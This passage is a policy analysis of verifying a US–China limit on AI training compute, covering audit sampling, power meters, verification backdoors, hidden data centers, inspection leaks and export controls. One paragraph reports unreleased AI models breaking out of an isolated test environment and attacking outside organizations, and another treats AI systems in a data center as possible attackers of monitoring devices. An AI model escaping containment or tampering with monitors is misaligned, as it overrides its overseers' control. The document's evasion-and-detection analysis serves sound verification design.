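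Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to a power meter, which has no key. A state that knows which patterns the meter's software detects can use a copy to practice disguising its work. The verifier could reduce this risk by publishing the meter's hardware design and keeping some of the analysis software secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* allows for such a split, since openness does not require disclosing every detail. The prover needs to know what data leaves its building, but not every test the verifier runs on that data. However, the prover could not contest an accusation based on a secret test. An alarm from secret software should therefore trigger only a check by a published method, such as recomputation.

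### Sensitivity and sampling rates

An auditor who checks 3,200 random records has about a 96 percent chance of catching a developer that falsifies one in a thousand. A developer who knows the number of checks can falsify one record in ten thousand instead, which lowers the chance to

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 27 percent

Knowing the rate clearly helps this cheater, but the violation may be too small to matter. Consider a data center with 100,000 chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. The center would perform about 1.3×10²⁷ operations a year. If every record covers the same amount of work, falsifying 0.01 percent of them would hide about 1.3×10²³ operations, or just over 1 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. To hide a full 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would have to falsify about 0.8 percent of the records, and 3,200 checks would almost certainly catch that.

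The two governments should therefore decide what size of violation matters and then calculate how many checks they need to detect it. If hiding the violation requires falsifying 0.8 percent of the records, fewer than 600 checks give a 99 percent chance of detection. If it requires falsifying only 0.01 percent, they need about 30,000 checks for a 95 percent chance. They could also repeat a smaller audit. If a developer falsified 0.01 percent of its records every month, an auditor making 3,200 checks each month would have about a 98 percent chance of detecting it within a year.

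Even a 27 percent risk of detection may deter some governments. If a violation brings no benefit once it is discovered, a government gains on average by cheating unless the harm from exposure is more than about 2.7 times the benefit of going undetected.

An auditor with a fixed budget does better to spread its checks evenly across audits and announce the number than to vary the number secretly, because each extra check in an audit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. Suppose the auditor secretly makes 32,000 checks in a quarter of its audits and 3,200 in the rest, an average of 10,400. A developer that falsifies 0.01 percent of the records faces about a 45 percent chance of detection. If the auditor openly made 10,400 checks every time, the chance would be about 65 percent.

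Knowing the sensitivity of a physical sensor helps a cheater more, because a violation within the sensor's margin of error may go undetected every time. If a power meter could be wrong by 2 percent, for example, the data center with 100,000 chips could hide about 2.5×10²⁵ operations a year, well over the cap. Baker and colleagues think sensors outside the chip suit agreements where a small share of undeclared compute is not a major concern. They expect this to be the case mainly in the early years, because over time developers will need less compute to reach a given capability and will have more of it.

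A state could estimate the meter's error by testing the meter on its own chips, so joint development would mostly let it learn the error sooner. The other side would also learn from joint measurements how much it has to rely on other checks.

### The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1960

In early 1958 the Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to join it. According to the National Security Archive, before deciding whether to stop testing, the American and British leaders agreed with Nikita Khrushchev to ask scientific experts how a ban could be monitored. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account, that the experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. A single team represented four Western countries, and the Soviet Union and three of its allies sent delegations. The experts studied air samples and sound, seismic and electromagnetic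 signals, and concluded that a monitoring system was technically feasible.

The consensus soon broke down. Measurements from American underground tests that autumn suggested that the experts had been too optimistic. In 1959 American scientists raised a more troubling theory, that a large underground cavity would muffle an explosion inside it, so that distant seismometers would record a much smaller one. Officials called such a cavity a "Latter hole", after the physicist Albert Latter.

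In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, James Killian, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, wrote to his successor, George Kistiakowsky, proposing experiments to test the muffling theory "with information fully available to both sides". If the experiments showed very strong muffling, Killian wrote, negotiators might have to drastically change or drop the planned phase of monitoring for underground tests. If the Soviet Union refused the proposal, the United States would at least have shown its sincerity. Killian was willing to let the Soviets learn how well a method of evasion worked.

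The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the United States had been pressing for technical talks on underground detection since January 1959. The Soviet Union eventually accepted, and the talks opened on November 25. The scientists split along national lines in interpreting the data, and the Americans emphasized the limits of monitoring. In February 1960, the White House's *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* conceded that the talks had ended with minimal agreement. The two sides later agreed on a program of research on underground explosions, but in June the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Ban Talks* reported that the Soviet Union had made a "sudden about-face" on joining it.

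Later experiments showed that muffling works. In 1966, American scientists set off a small nuclear explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. At that ratio, a one-kiloton test would produce a seismic signal like that of an explosion of about 14 tons.

The dispute only weakly supports the claim that joint work teaches states how to cheat. American scientists discovered the method by asking how the Soviet Union might cheat, and a capable weapons laboratory could have worked out the same physics on its own. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, so neither superpower needed to hide an underground test, and nobody learned whether disclosing the method would have helped a cheater. The discovery did damage by undermining American confidence in a system that experts had already endorsed. Scientists working on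 AI verification would do better to look for ways to evade a limit before telling their governments that it can be verified.

Another American theory was that the friendly discussions in 1958 had shown Soviet scientists how far they lagged in nuclear weapons, so Moscow lost interest in a test ban. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles attributed this theory to some Western experts. It was speculation, and the Soviet Union went on negotiating. But engineers from a country that is behind in AI could draw similar conclusions from a joint project, even if nobody revealed a blind spot.

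### Flaws found in testing

A flaw found in testing is far more useful to a cheater than the design or the sampling rate, because the cheater may be able to get around the tool until someone fixes the flaw. Fixing a flaw in a chip's circuits usually requires replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices would presumably be cheaper to replace, but a government might have to keep relying on a flawed device for years while factories made new ones.

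Joint testing is much safer before mass production than after. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots, having the best available attackers test them, and only then manufacturing the devices. If a joint team finds a flaw in a prototype, the designers can fix it, and what the rival learned about that flaw loses most of its value.

Each team would have a reason to withhold some of the flaws it found. Suppose Chinese testers discovered five flaws in a prototype and reported four. The designers could repair those four, while China kept the fifth for possible use. If China had tested the finished device alone, it might have found all five and reported none. Joint testing makes matters worse only if the Chinese team finds the unreported flaw through access it would not otherwise have had, such as the American team's records of failed tests.

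The two governments could limit that access. Each could test prototypes privately and share a flaw as soon as it had a repair to propose. If a device were already in use, the verifier might first have to strengthen another check, because the prover could exploit the flaw before it was repaired.

A testing contest would not find every weakness. IFP points out that attacks on a prototype probably wouldn't reveal that someone could defeat the system by blackmailing an employee or planting a hardware backdoor. It suggests that experts also review the designs on paper before the contest. American and Chinese panels could review the same documents separately, without sharing their countries' methods of attack.

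### Verification backdoors

A partner could also plant a hidden flaw, or verification backdoor, in a shared tool. Bucknall and colleagues expect backdoors to be much harder to hide in some mechanisms than in others. A short program that compares two hashes has little room for hidden functions, while a complex security chip has a lot. If each country developed its tools separately, the danger would remain, because a country could plant a backdoor in its own device.

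Bucknall and colleagues recommend open development with large bounties as a safeguard, but the bounties would need to be much larger than those companies pay today. Baker and colleagues report that companies rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws, and that Nvidia said it had no bounty program. Governments could afford to pay more, since 100 bounties of $10 million each would cost less than 1 percent of the $120 billion needed to replace the H100s.

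Separate builds, such as Aarne and Petrie's paired security processors or the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, offer protection without depending on an outsider coming forward. But if the flaw is in the shared specification, every build that follows it correctly will have the flaw too, so reviewers from both countries should examine the specification especially closely.

Mutual red-teaming, in which each side attacks the other's work, could also measure how well reviewers find flaws. Each team could hide 20 harmless test flaws in a prototype and count how many the other found. If the reviewers found 15, they would probably miss about a quarter of similar flaws. A real saboteur would try to hide a backdoor better than the test flaws were hidden, so the test would overestimate the reviewers' ability to find one.

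Planting a backdoor also involves people who could reveal it. A hardware manufacturing specialist told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the process requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A state could pressure these employees to keep quiet, but it would still have to trust many of them with the secret.

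### AI models that find flaws

Tools that depend on flaws staying undiscovered are becoming riskier to rely on. IFP estimates that AI cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. If that pace held, they would double almost five times during a two-year development project. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models found exploits in software they had access to, broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked outside organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

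The United States could not expect to keep advanced AI cyber capabilities to itself for long. IFP calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos a significant jump in cyber capability and estimates that Chinese organizations will be able to deploy a comparable model widely by the end of 2026. Both countries could then use AI to search a verification tool for flaws, whether or not they had developed the tool together.

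This strengthens the case for publishing the design before production starts, when both sides can search it for flaws with their best models and changes are still cheap. Baker and colleagues also think that AI could reduce the cost of formal verification and make it practical for more software and hardware. If the design stays secret until the devices are in use, a rival that obtains a copy can run the same search and keep the results to itself. Publishing the design of a device that is already installed and can't be updated would be riskier, because attackers might find its flaws faster than factories could replace it.

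Better software skills would not help a cheater much against some forms of verification. A model that can break into a server cannot predict a fair random draw or make a data center use less power. But a monitoring device has to resist tampering by the AI systems in the data center as well as by their owner. IFP warns that some verification mechanisms could give attackers more ways into a data center, and it includes the models running there among the possible attackers.

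### Hidden data centers

Secrecy is most valuable in the search for undeclared compute. An auditor can publish the share of records it samples because the developer has already listed them. Nobody has a complete list of hidden data centers, so an intelligence agency has to look for signs such as unusual buildings, power use or purchases, or employees who talk. If a government knew which signs the other side could detect, it might avoid producing them, and if it learned the names of informants, it could arrest them.

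*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, divides verification into three problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding hidden capacity. It argues that the search for hidden capacity will fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can still monitor each known chip, but smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

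The table gives the paper's detection limits for sites with different numbers of H100 chips or their equivalent. It also shows how long each site would take to perform 10²⁵ operations if each chip performed 4×10¹⁴ per second.

| Hidden chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 days | Hard to conceal, but not impossible |
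| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 29 days | Mostly detectable unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 9.5 months | Hard to distinguish from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 8 years | No distinctive outward feature |

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore close to the lowest that states could enforce by satellite. A site with 10,000 chips could exceed it within about a month, and one with 1,000 chips within a year. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could exceed in 29 days.

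The detection limit of about 10,000 chips rests on a single public study. Its software found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but *How to Catch a GPU* cannot assess their secret methods. A state that hid a site would also make their work harder.

Sales and ownership records set a rough upper bound on hidden capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, which the paper cites, researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, further work could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those chips could still fill many hidden sites of 10,000 each.

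Random inspections would be unlikely to catch a violation at a single data center. The paper cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If one of 30,000 were breaking the rules and inspectors visited 300 at random, they would have a 1 percent chance of finding it. The estimate covers only known data centers, so a site disguised as something else would not be on the list inspectors choose from. Inspectors therefore need tips, which intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can provide.

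IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign compute, using satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain. The agencies would matter even more if governments wanted a deal before other verification tools were ready.

Each state can do this work on its own because much of it doesn't require a rival's permission. Satellites can photograph a rival's territory without its help, although aircraft need access to its airspace and utility records usually require its cooperation. Baker and colleagues add that states have spent decades building intelligence services, while international bodies have far less experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. Giving an international body the power to spy would also expose its members to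 new risks. Countries with weaker services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to catch the other cheating.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise separates methods for finding covert projects from methods for checking declared chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort based on its own intelligence services, alongside the coalition's technical body. It also borrows a rule from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which let each side use satellites and other "national technical means" of verification and barred it from interfering with the other's. Negotiators can agree on such a rule without revealing what their satellites can see.

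Joint work can still narrow the search. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that if both countries track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, the agencies only need to find chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. The two countries could also agree in advance on how to inspect a suspected site. An agency could then name a building without explaining how the building came under suspicion, and inspectors could look for evidence that both governments could discuss openly.

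## What inspectors learn beyond compliance

Collateral intelligence is anything inspectors learn beyond what they need to judge compliance. Inspectors who enter a suspicious building to look for undeclared chips, for example, also see everything else inside. If the building turns out to be an ordinary data center, its owner has broken no rule, but a rival now knows the site's layout, its equipment and perhaps which government agency rents space there.

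Collateral intelligence, meaning what inspectors learn beyond compliance, hurts the inspected side even if that side complies fully. An honest government may therefore have as much reason as a dishonest one to keep inspectors out. This problem is different from knowledge that helps a cheater, such as a detector's blind spot, which endangers the side that relies on the detector.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

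Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare mainly because states refuse inspections, which would show whether they are complying but would also help their rivals in a war or an arms race. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to arm less. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they seldom do, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

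In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitoring state can offer a settlement of their disputes or resort to conflict, which here covers anything from invasion or support for a coup to building up its own weapons. A deal deters secret arming only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Monitoring detects a secret program in a given period with probability τ. The program costs *k* per period and succeeds with probability λ. *G* is how much better off the cheater is after success than after punishment, and *S* is what the two states together save by having a deal. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts later gains. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

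Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program costs 5 units per period and succeeds with probability 0.1, success is worth 290 units, the deal saves 26 units, and δ is 0.9. Monitoring then has to have at least an 89 percent chance of detecting cheating in each period. If success were worth only 200 units, 51 percent would be enough.

If satellites and spies can provide the required 89 percent chance of detecting a violation, the two states can sign without inspections. Otherwise the monitored state has to provide access, and it can safely provide only so much. Beyond that limit, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If the most access the monitored state can safely provide gives a 95 percent chance of detection, any level between 89 and 95 percent works for both sides. If it gives only a 70 percent chance, no level works for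 both.

An agreement is impossible when a state's own intelligence cannot detect cheating reliably enough and inspectors would need more access to detect it than the other side can safely grant. This is more likely when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is also more likely when other secrets are kept in the same place.

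Mark Daley of Western University in Canada applies this reasoning to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Daley notes that a large training cluster is easier to observe than a biology laboratory because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. But the same cluster may also run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

The model also implies that rivals could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. This assumes that conflict harms the two sides more than a settlement would. Daley points out that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead in AI might not want limits at all, however discreet the inspections.

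### Warships, weapons and Saddam's palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain objected. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and if inspectors had reported this, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Beyond checking compliance, inspectors can thus expose a state's weaknesses as well as its strengths. The Chinese government might similarly want to hide how often its domestically made AI chips fail, and the American government might want to hide how many chips are idle for lack of power.

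During the Cold War, officials discussed the trade-off openly among themselves. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, from 1951, recommended that inspectors check numbers, types and sizes, but not technical specifications or manufacturing processes. The agency thought the United States could gain more than the Soviet Union in the early stages, because the Soviets already knew far more about America than the Americans knew about them.

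The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* gives later examples. According to a 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet Union mainly feared that inspections would reveal targets for an attack. In 1984 the office of the US defense secretary wanted a chemical weapons treaty to allow inspections of every government facility. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that any country could get into unrelated secret sites just by filing a complaint.

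In Iraq, intelligence agencies exploited inspections, according to Coe and Vaynman, who rely largely on a study by Gregory Koblentz. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from a UN commission called UNSCOM had to establish whether Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

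The most disputed sites were those where weapons secrets and Saddam's personal security were hard to separate. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed weapons programs and protected Saddam. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger to the regime. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

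Iraq had also given the inspectors good reason for suspicion. It concealed most of its biological weapons program for years after the Gulf War and planned to resume its weapons programs once sanctions ended. Koblentz found no evidence for a common alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off is speculative. But the case shows that a neutral inspectorate offers little protection if a member state's spies can join it.

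Coe and Vaynman's evidence is weaker on how often the trade-off actually prevents agreements. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how many deals the fear of espionage prevented. Governments can also use verification as an excuse, as some American officials apparently did in the dispute over nuclear test limits. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspections were harmless, the two sides could accept as many as the most suspicious officials demanded. More inspections would satisfy officials who feared cheating, but not those who wanted to keep testing regardless of what inspectors found.

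### Inside a data center

Baker and colleagues divide verification of an AI agreement into four tasks: confirming declarations, checking declared work against the rules, finding undeclared work on declared chips, and finding undeclared chips. The table applies these tasks to the information inspectors could collect under a cap on training compute.

| Information | Tasks that need it | Tasks that don't | What else a rival could learn |
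|---|---|---|---|
| Number and types of chips | Declarations, undeclared work, undeclared chips | Rules, if the count of compute starts from the model | How quickly the country could mobilize compute |
| Network layout | Declarations (how the developer divided the run among chips), undeclared work (links to the outside) | Rules, undeclared chips | Bottlenecks and weak points |
| Power and cooling | Undeclared work, undeclared chips | Declarations, rules | Which equipment a saboteur would have to disable |
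| Security systems | Undeclared work, but only the protection of the monitored area | Declarations, rules, undeclared chips | How to break in |
| Model size | Declarations, rules | Undeclared work, undeclared chips | How much the model costs to run |
| Training recipe | Declarations, rules about data or methods | Undeclared work, undeclared chips | How to train a similar model |
| Customer data | Declarations and undeclared work, if the verifier repeats answers to customers | Rules on training, undeclared chips | Who uses the model and for what |
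| Location | Undeclared work, undeclared chips | Declarations, rules | Where to aim an attack |

A sealed cluster can repeat the work and release only the result, so no human inspector has to see the training recipe or the customer data, which are probably the most valuable secrets to steal. The cluster can also hide the model's size by releasing only the total compute, or only whether the total is under the cap. For example, a total of 6×10²⁴ FLOP could come from a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens or from one with 500 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion.

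Inspectors need to know how many chips a country has and where they are. The CIA's old rule of counting equipment without studying it helps less with AI, because the number of chips is itself strategic information. An inventory could also reveal chips a company obtained in violation of American export controls.

Revealing what a large data center is for can do much more harm than revealing where it is, since a site that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites anyway. Daley warns that monitors could learn which facilities support national security work. A government could move that work to separate buildings and exclude them from monitoring, but its rival would then want proof that nobody was training a forbidden model there, much as inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam's palaces.

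How much inspectors learn about the network depends on the tool. A gateway at the edge of the cluster requires them to know every link to the outside, but taps on the links between chips would show them much of the internal layout. Inspectors are also likely to notice the owner's cameras, locks and guard posts on the way in. The owner could reveal less by protecting the monitored area with a separate set of locks and seals that both governments know, and keeping its other defenses out of sight.

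### Small disclosures that add up

A year of reports reveals a lot, even though a single report may reveal almost nothing. Daley gives the example of attestations that show only totals, which could over time reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of which chips were available could show how reliable a country's equipment is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

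A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal more than whether a state complied. Suppose the verifier may ask whether a training run exceeded some amount of compute and can choose a new amount each time. By halving the remaining range with each question, it could narrow the total to one of 1,024 equal intervals after ten answers. The two governments should therefore fix the question in advance and limit how often the verifier may ask it.

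Reporting on a fixed schedule would hide when experiments start and finish, but it could also delay the discovery of a violation. A site with 10,000 H100 chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, so a monthly report might arrive after the developer had finished the forbidden model. Daley notes that detecting a run only after it has finished provides information but no warning.

In Daley's account, these problems make each other worse. A government that fears such inferences provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Skeptics in the rival's government then demand more access, which makes the first government more fearful. Better analysis lets verifiers detect more cheating from the same data, which can reduce the access they need. But it also reveals more secrets from that data, so the other side can safely grant less access. Agreement becomes easier only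 if the access verifiers need falls faster than the access the other side can safely grant.

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) lists three factors that determine how a technology affects arms control: its effect on what states can monitor unilaterally, its effect on concealment, and "demonstrable control over information". Daley proposes a requirement similar to the third for AI monitoring, called "filterability", under which the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this is achievable against a state. The best evidence so far comes from research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks.

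### Ways to show inspectors less

The simplest remedy is to limit what the instruments can record. When President Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, the Soviet Union rejected them as spying. The Open Skies Treaty, which came decades later, addresses this fear with certified, limited-resolution sensors and preflight inspections. Bucknall and colleagues add that the observed country may even supply the aircraft. By the time of the treaty, satellites were already photographing the same territory, so the flights exposed less than they would have in 1955.

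The two governments could limit the sampling rate of a power meter in the same way. A slower meter would reveal less about the model's internal design, but it could also miss signs of training. Negotiators can blur details in a camera image that they don't need, but the details in a power reading that expose a forbidden run may also expose a secret technique.

Another remedy is managed access, which lets inspectors into a site while the host controls what they see. The host might cover unrelated equipment, switch off screens and choose the route through the building. If the covers leave doubt about compliance, the host has to offer another way to resolve it. In a data center, inspectors might choose a few covered racks at random and count the chips inside without learning who uses them.

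Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a similar approach. The United States had first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether each departing missile was of the banned type but reveal no technical details of permitted ones. American officials accepted the risk that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. States could likewise tolerate small violations of a cap on AI training, but not of a ban on one dangerous model.

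Devices can also send the verifier only hashes, or fingerprints, of the data, as the gateway Cankaya and colleagues designed would. But the number of hashes reveals how much traffic the data center handles, and therefore something about its business. The prover could add meaningless traffic to keep the total constant, but it would have to store and account for that traffic too.

AI inspectors could answer questions that are too complicated for a fixed test, such as whether a developer really discarded a training run. Both governments would first approve an AI model, the wording of one question and the possible answers. Technicians would run the model on the secret files on an isolated machine in the inspected party's building. They would then wipe the machine's memory and prove that they had wiped it.

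Even if the verifier had secretly rigged the model, a yes-or-no answer could reveal only one bit of information, provided the machine was isolated. The verifier's risk has no such limit, because the prover might fill its files with text that misled the model, and a single wrong answer could hide a large violation. A finding of "breach" would also be hard to act on, since explaining it would reveal what the model had read. The governments would need to agree on a next step, such as having a second model, supplied by the prover, examine the same files.

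### What joint research exposes

Inspections would reveal most of the sensitive information regardless of who had developed the tools. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developing verification mechanisms could give rivals such information, but their example is inspectors in data centers learning about the installed hardware and its vulnerabilities. Two governments that had built their tools separately would face the same danger once inspections began, so this is an objection to intrusive agreements more than to joint development.

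Joint research also exposes some information, starting with any chip designs the engineers need to see. Each team learns how skilled the other is and may infer from the other's questions what its government worries about. Both sides give up this information before any treaty exists, so if the talks later fail, neither gets a limit on its rival in return.

On the other hand, joint research gives each side a chance to reduce what later inspections will reveal. Chinese and American engineers who design a power meter together can each object to a sampling rate that would give away too much. A country that designed the meter alone would have little reason to protect the other's secrets. Collateral intelligence is therefore also an argument for joint work, at least on the parts of a device that limit what information leaves the building.

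A mock data center could prevent much of the early exposure. The two countries could fill a small building with chips bought on the open market, train a public model such as Open-1B and invent the customers. Even the building's location and security systems would not be sensitive. British and Norwegian engineers did something similar when they practiced inspections on a mock nuclear weapon.

The mock site would still use real hardware, so if Chinese engineers found a flaw in an Nvidia chip there, every chip of that model would have it. The teams could limit this risk by studying only the monitoring devices and treating the AI chips as sealed boxes, but they would still learn about each other's skills.

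The hosts also can't test whether a monitoring system protects secrets in a building that has none, so they would have to invent some. Suppose they chose 20 facts, such as the size of the model or the week in which a run restarted, and gave the visiting team four possible answers for each. The visitors would see only what the monitoring system was supposed to release. They would get about five right by guessing. If they got 12 or more right, the system would almost certainly be leaking, since guessing would do that less than once in 1,000 attempts.

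Passing this test at the mock site would not prove that the system was safe at full scale. A few dozen chips cannot reproduce the failures, traffic and power use of 100,000, and a rival might learn more from the larger site. Each government could therefore repeat the test privately in one of its own data centers, with its own analysts playing the rival. It could use the results to decide whether to accept the system, without having to share them.

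## How export controls obstruct joint work on chips

American engineers might need their government's permission to show Chinese colleagues how the hardware works, even in a mock data center with a public model. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, along with the software and technology needed to design and make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

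### When a conversation counts as an export

Suppose an American chip designer explains an unpublished security circuit to a Chinese citizen in California. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing leaves the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, inspection can count as a release, just as speech can. If the visitor could learn controlled technology by examining an opened device, the designer might need a license to show it.

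The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs. Reviewers looking for a backdoor need the source code, so exempting object code does little to help a joint team. Sending either version to China counts as an ordinary export.

Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The recipient matters most if it is on the Entity List, which names organizations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. According to the Federal Register (2024), exporters need a license to supply a listed organization with whichever items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) its entry specifies. These can include ordinary equipment such as a power meter. The usual license exceptions don't apply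 unless the entry allows them.

The Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List in March 2025. The academy is a nonprofit laboratory that publishes open models and has hosted meetings of Chinese and Western AI safety researchers, so it would be an obvious partner for verification research. The department revises the list periodically and sets separate terms for each organization. An American laboratory would therefore have to check the academy's current entry before sending it a device or unpublished code.

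China also restricts exports. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers giving controlled goods, technology or data to foreign organizations and individuals. A joint project could need licenses from both governments.

### What researchers can share without a license

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software are not subject to the US Export Administration Regulations once anyone can obtain and redistribute them. Engineers from both countries can therefore discuss a published chip design such as OpenTitan or attack a published recomputation protocol. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* make an exception to this rule for encryption code. Attestation relies on cryptography, so a team would have to check whether the exception covers its code, even if it published everything.

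BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results that researchers intend to publish. BIS confirms that a collaboration limited to such research needs no license even if the partner is on the Entity List. Americans could study tamper-evident enclosures with the Beijing academy on these terms. But the exemption doesn't cover controlled information that somebody brings into the project. Nvidia could need a license to give the team unpublished circuit drawings, even if the team planned to publish all its findings.

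The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows a temporary delay in publication to protect patent rights, but results that researchers decide to keep restricted can lose their exemption from export controls. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. An American who found a flaw in an enclosure might therefore need a license to share it privately with the team's Chinese members, but not to publish it.

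Work on technical standards has its own exemption, which took BIS five years to settle. After the Commerce Department listed the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, American companies stopped sharing information in standards bodies because they were unsure what they could legally say. One organization told BIS that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend. Another commenter warned that listed companies shut out of these bodies might stop reporting security flaws they found. BIS decided that losing American influence over standards was more dangerous than releasing low-level technology to listed organizations.

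Since July 2024, the EAR has exempted some technology and software released for work on a standard that is published or meant for publication. The exemption covers only items in the least controlled categories or those that concern certain cryptographic functions. The two countries could use it to agree on the format of an attestation report and the tests that a device must pass, but not to exchange the design of an advanced AI chip or to ship hardware.

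The exemption may also cover some joint testing. Commenters described "plugfests", at which competing manufacturers privately connect their products to find out why they don't work together. Under the Federal Register text, standards work includes implementing a standard and assessing conformity with it. A plugfest held to find false alarms in verification devices might therefore qualify.

The table applies these rules to some of the joint work that rivals might attempt.

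| Joint activity | Likely treatment under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Attacking a published recomputation protocol | No license |
| Writing a public standard for attestation reports | No license if the shared material is low-level or within the cryptography exemption |
| Studying enclosures and publishing all results | No license for the results, but possibly one for unpublished material used in the research |
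| Reviewing the unpublished design of an advanced Nvidia chip | License |
| Sending an H100 to a laboratory in China | License |
| Sending a power meter to a listed organization | License if the organization's entry covers all items |

A trusted cluster for repeating parts of a training run would be among the hardest projects to license, because the verifier supplies the cluster's chips. The United States might have to export its own AI chips to China to check a Chinese developer.

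### The rules in December 2026

The United States loosened and tightened its controls during 2026. According to The Lobby News, on January 15 the Bureau of Industry and Security began deciding case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, instead of presuming denial. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling even licensed H200s to China.

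On November 19 BIS extended the controls to remote access. According to BIS (2026), the change is meant to stop Chinese companies and others from avoiding the restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also withdrew a separate control on AI model weights, which the government had never enforced.

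The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. A joint test site with a few dozen chips would stay far below the threshold, but a realistic pilot with several thousand would exceed it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers using remote access to train models for Chinese entities.

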